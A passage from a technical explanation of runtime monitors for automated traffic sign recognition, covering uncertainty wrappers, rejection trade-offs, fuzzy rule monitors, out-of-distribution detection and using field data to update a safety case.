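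The wrapper in the last row has a second decision tree, whose inputs also describe how the readings changed during the approach. Two of these additional inputs were enough to reach the best score: the share of readings that agree with the current answer, and the sum of the certainties of those readings.

This wrapper gave its lowest estimate, a 0.72% chance of error, for 65.9% of the answers. If that limit holds, the remaining answers must have an error rate of about 15% or more, since the overall rate is 5.57%. The wrapper can therefore separate fairly reliable answers from unreliable ones, which a single average cannot do.

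The 99.9% confidence in the 0.72% limit is less certain. Supporting it would take at least 956 independent samples without an error, and the calibration data contain only 392 physical signs. Showing each sign in 28 kinds of artificial weather adds some variety but no new signs. Groß and colleagues expect the results to carry over to natural images because their artificial deficits are realistic, but a safety case would need a comparison with real rain and dirt. The car would also have to measure the conditions itself, and mistakes in those measurements would put images in the wrong group.

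### Error rate and share rejected

A monitor changes which metrics a safety case needs. It can greatly reduce the error rate among accepted readings, but only by rejecting some readings, so the developer also has to report the share rejected.

Suppose a recogniser reads 1,000 signs and gets 50 wrong. The monitor rejects every reading whose estimated chance of error is above a threshold. The following invented figures show three thresholds:

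| Threshold | Wrong readings rejected | Correct readings rejected | Readings accepted | Error rate among accepted readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Lenient | 20 | 20 | 960 | 3.1% |
| Medium | 35 | 95 | 870 | 1.7% |
| Strict | 45 | 355 | 600 | 0.8% |

Moving from the medium to the strict threshold halves the error rate, but the monitor rejects another 260 correct readings to catch ten more errors.

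Dario and colleagues, like the developers of the fuzzy monitor described below, use three metrics for this trade-off. At the medium threshold, as shares of all readings, the safety gain (errors caught) is 3.5%, the residual hazard (errors accepted) is 1.5% and the availability cost (correct readings rejected) is 9.5%. A positive safety gain does not prove that a monitor works, because one that rejected 13% of the readings at random would catch six or seven of the 50 errors but leave the error rate among accepted readings at 5%.

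These figures also have to be separate for each condition. Here is the medium threshold again, with 900 signs by day and 100 on rainy nights:

| Condition | Signs | Wrong without the monitor | Rejected | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 50 (6%) | 850 | 12 (1.4%) |
| Rainy night | 100 | 30 (30%) | 80 (80%) | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 130 (13%) | 870 | 15 (1.7%) |

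The overall error rate of 1.7% would meet the 2% limit in the example safety case, but the rate on rainy nights would not. The function is also practically unavailable then, although the overall rejection rate is only 13%. Excluding rainy nights from the ODD would be more honest.

Rejection also increases the number of signs needed for testing. The example safety case used 500 signs for rainy nights. If the monitor rejects 80% of readings, the developer needs about 2,500 signs to get 500 accepted readings.

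### Responding to a rejection

The consequences of rejecting a reading depend on what the car does next. If the car keeps the previous speed limit, a rejection has the same effect as missing the sign. At the medium threshold, the monitor would then prevent 35 wrong readings but turn 95 correct ones into misses.

It is better for a dashboard display to show the current limit as unknown, so that the driver knows to look for the next sign. A speed controller should not brake sharply on a motorway just because it failed to read a sign.

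Ferreira and colleagues warn that the usual responses in automated driving can create new hazards. Handing control back to a human driver is dangerous if the situation demands a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. They also list ways to recover a usable answer, such as removing haze from the image with software, switching to a backup sensor, or giving a less specific answer, like "vehicle" when the system cannot tell a car from a truck. For a speed limit sign, the less specific answer would be "new speed limit, number unclear", so the driver would at least know that the old limit has ended.

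The developer has to test the recogniser, the monitor and the response together, because a correct rejection is useless if the warning reaches the driver after the car has passed through the village.

### The fuzzy monitor and its readable rules

Engineers need human-readable rules to understand why a monitor rejected an image. Salvi and colleagues used groups of similar conditions in their safety case for a car detector and also turned those groups into a monitor.

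Each group has a prototype, which describes its typical conditions. A rule says, for example, that the detector is likely to miss an object if conditions resemble a clear night on a city street with a brightness of 18 and low contrast. The monitor is "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree. If o stands for the current conditions, p for the prototype and σ for the spread of the group, the degree of membership is

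$$\mu(o)=\frac{1}{1+\lVert o-p\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

It is 1 at the prototype and falls to 0.5 at a distance of σ.

Salvi and colleagues used 8,753 street images from BDD100k, 70% of them to learn the rules and 30% to check them. The conditions were weather, type of street, time of day and five measures of image quality. The algorithm found ten groups and classed two as unreliable: the dark city streets just described, and some city streets in overcast daylight. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the ODD, which left 87% of the images used for checking.

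They then tested how well the monitor could catch the detector's remaining errors, compared with four alternatives. They counted errors in two ways, first any missed object and then only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. The shares caught in this table follow from their published safety gains and residual hazards:

| Monitor | Images with any miss: caught | Images without a miss: rejected, as a share of all images | Images with a hazardous miss: caught | Images without a hazardous miss: rejected, as a share of all images |
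|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 24% | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 39% | 21% | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 21% | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 7% | 5% | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 4% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

Salvi and colleagues claim that their monitor improved safety more than the others. Their own figures contradict this, because it caught the fewest errors by either count and none of the hazardous ones. It reduced availability only slightly, but a monitor that never rejected anything would score almost as well in this table. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by rejecting more than three quarters of all images.

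They attribute the small safety gain to the restricted ODD, which they argue leaves little to improve. However, about 40% of the test images still contained a missed object, so there were many misses left to catch. The argument is stronger for hazardous misses, which occurred in only about a dozen images. That small number also makes the comparison between monitors very uncertain.

The monitors in this comparison were also apparently not all tested in the same way. On the same images, the errors a monitor catches and the errors it accepts should add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the published figures this total varies from 40% to 47% of the images.

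The rules are more useful for writing an ODD than for catching errors on the road. An engineer can read the rule about dark city streets, collect more images of such streets and decide whether to exclude them from the ODD. The exclusion in the published ODD gives exact values, such as a brightness of 18.167, but a usable exclusion needs a range. Salvi and colleagues also caution that a single prototype may not represent its group well.

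### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A wrapper or a set of rules can only use conditions that the developer thought of measuring. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to cover other conditions by flagging inputs unlike the training data. One common method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images. If it reconstructs a new image badly, the image is probably unlike the training images. Other methods measure how far the recogniser's internal values for the new image are from its values for the training images.

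However, the recogniser does not always misread unfamiliar inputs. It may correctly read a sign through a pattern of dirt it has never encountered, and it may misread a clean sign of a common type. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how much the difference between unfamiliar and misclassified inputs matters for general image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*.

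One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers doubled the images' brightness. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one, while letting through the errors on the ordinary images.

Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. In most of the 18 experiments where the unfamiliar images showed objects of unknown types, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar ones. The experiments used small photographs and house numbers, so the percentages do not apply to road signs, but a perfect detector would also miss a classifier's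 errors on familiar images of road signs.

They conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, including errors on ordinary images. The choice of metric also affects which monitor looks best. In their comparison of six monitors, ranking by detection of unfamiliar images gave a different order from ranking by detection of errors.

Even when a detector catches most unfamiliar signs, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is of an unknown type, and a detector flags 95% of those signs but also 5% of the familiar ones. Among 100,000 signs, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. A driver who loses the display at one sign in twenty for no visible reason may switch the function off. A single missed alarm is more dangerous than a single false one, because the car shows a wrong limit as if it were reliable.

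Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend stating the requirement for a detector as a pair of rates, such as the highest acceptable false alarm rate at a given detection rate for unfamiliar inputs. The detection rate is harder to support with evidence. Kläs and colleagues explain that a developer can measure the false alarm rate on familiar data, but can compare detection rates only on chosen examples of unfamiliar data. For example, a detector that recognises Chinese signs as unfamiliar may still accept a decorative board as familiar.

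### Finding misses that nobody noticed

Most of these monitors check the recogniser's answers, so they have nothing to reject when it misses a sign completely. The driver may not notice the miss either. Detecting it requires information other than the recogniser's answers.

If the recogniser finds a sign at 20 metres but not at 60, the later images show that it missed the sign earlier. A sign that repeatedly appears and disappears in the output is also suspicious. Ferreira and colleagues describe a method that compares detections from two cameras and treats disagreements as possible misses. Lidar can also reveal a sign that the camera missed. Dario and colleagues also cite a monitor by Rahman and others that uses the detector's internal values to look for missed traffic signs.

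Another check is to compare the recogniser's output with a map. If the map lists 900 signs on roads that a fleet of cars has used, and the recogniser missed 30 of them, its miss rate on those signs is 3.3%, assuming they are all still there. This rate excludes temporary signs at roadworks, which are not on the map and may be harder to recognise.

All these methods miss errors that both sources share. In dense fog, for example, two cameras can overlook the same sign. So the developer also needs people to label a random sample of recordings, including ones without alarms.

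Ferreira and colleagues report that companies commonly store large numbers of images during operation for later labelling and retraining. Storing only the images flagged by the monitor would save space but miss many errors. Suppose a fleet passes a million signs and the monitor flags 2% of the readings. If 40% of the flagged readings and 0.5% of the others are wrong, there are 8,000 flagged errors and 4,900 unflagged ones. The developer would therefore miss more than a third of the errors. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged readings would contain only about five errors, so finding them requires checking many readings.

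### From field data back to the safety case

Suppose the recordings show that the recogniser often fails when the sun is low behind a sign. The developer first sorts the errors by cause, using the checks for gaps in the data, the model or the specification. If the ODD description has no value for low sun, the developer adds one and must then decide whether the function may operate in that condition.

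The developer can use the failed signs to find the cause and can add them to the training data. They cannot be used to estimate the miss rate, because the developer selected them for being errors and the old model would fail on all of them. The test set needs a new random sample of signs in low sun, including signs that the recogniser read correctly.

Field data have also disproved the claim that the list of conditions was complete. The recordings may also show that rainy nights, or drivers using the function outside its ODD, are more common than the developer assumed. Either result changes the calculated overall risk even if the recogniser's error rate in each condition stays the same.

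The developer should decide in advance which results require action. In the example safety case, the limit for rainy nights is 2%. If a random sample of 500 signs from the field contains 20 errors (4%), chance is an unlikely explanation, because a recogniser exactly at the limit would make at least that many errors only about 3 times in 1,000. With a new sample every month, however, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises to about 4%.

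While engineers look for the cause, the manufacturer can switch the function off on rainy nights. According to Hodge and colleagues, alerts in operation can lead developers to retrain the model and its out-of-distribution detector, and to update the safety case and the ODD. The monitor has to change with the model because, as Guérin and colleagues point out, a different network makes different errors. An uncertainty wrapper calibrated on the old recogniser would apply that recogniser's error rates to the new one, so the developer has to recalibrate it before releasing the update.
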